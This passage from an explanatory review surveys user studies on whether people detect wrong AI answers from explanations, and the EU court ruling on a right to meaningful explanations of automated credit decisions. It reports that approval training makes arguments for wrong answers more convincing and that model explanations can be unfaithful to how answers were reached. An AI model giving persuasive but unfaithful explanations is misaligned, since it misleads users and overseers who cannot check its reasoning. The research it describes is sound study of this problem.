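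Some explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share just under half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

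These contradictions are a natural example of a revealing explanation, but training for human approval may remove them. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after such training, and people accepted more of them. Making an explanation more pleasant to read can therefore remove one of the few warnings available to someone who does not know the subject.

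More people read the evidence when it is put directly in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Participants could open two documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. They accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with a written explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% when the text instead explained why the AI was more or less certain. The differences in reliance between these groups were not statistically significant.

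Explanations replaced some of the reading. Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation, but only 55% to 57% of the time with one. This saves effort if the explanation summarizes the documents accurately, but people who read only the explanation can't tell whether it does.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a PDF. Explanations written by a language model made them faster but worse at detecting wrong answers. Showing them relevant passages from the PDF also saved time and was a good compromise for simple checks. For more complex checks, the full document may lead to more accurate judgments.

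More detailed evidence does not always help people, because reading it takes time and effort. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answer into separate claims, matches each one with evidence from scientific papers and marks the claims that have no support. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations. But they relied on its text just as much when editing it, apparently because checking was tiring and time was short.

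### Taking a justification for an account of the decision

Most of these studies test whether people can tell that an answer is wrong. Readers are even easier to mislead about how the model reached it. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had arrived at its answers. The step-by-step format convinced some of them, and the sources convinced others. Three participants firmly rejected the idea, and one of them said that ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful.

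Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the supporting explanations, although a different model had written them after the answer was known. They said yes for only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning traces, which could have influenced the answers.

Finding a trace helpful was a poor reason for participants to trust the model's answers. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

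### A legal right to an explanation

A person affected by an automated decision may have a legal right to know the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her insufficiently creditworthy.

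The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. A second Austrian court then had to decide what the company must disclose, and asked the Court of Justice what the regulation requires.

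The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. People need this explanation because they have a right to contest such decisions and cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

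This is a good argument for ordinary language. A formal proof, a list of model parameters or a long reasoning trace would probably fail the intelligibility requirement. But the words "actually applied" also appear to rule out explanations that are readable but unfaithful. Suppose a company tells an applicant that her income was too low, when the system rejected her because of her address. She might spend time proving that her income is higher than the company thinks, without changing the decision.

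CK's case contained a discrepancy of this kind. According to the second Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but Dun & Bradstreet had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice said that, if this was so, the company would have to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result.

Under the ruling, a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation does not have to describe everything that happens inside the system. For example, a company might tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if her income had been €200 a month higher. The company can test this counterfactual by changing the income and running the system again, so it does not have to rely on the system's own explanation of its decision, whose accuracy varies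 widely from test to test.

A true counterfactual can still mislead. If either a higher income or a different address would have changed the decision, mentioning only the income would hide the role of the address. The judgment says applicants must be able to understand which of their data the system used, so leaving out the address would probably not meet this requirement. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says they must also be able to understand how the system used the data.

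Proving that an explanation is unfaithful is harder. An expert appointed by the second Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of other people's scores, so that she could check the company's account. That court worried that a company could otherwise give false information without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It ruled that a company that cites trade secrets or other people's privacy to withhold information must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An applicant who receives a plausible letter may have no reason to ask for such a review.
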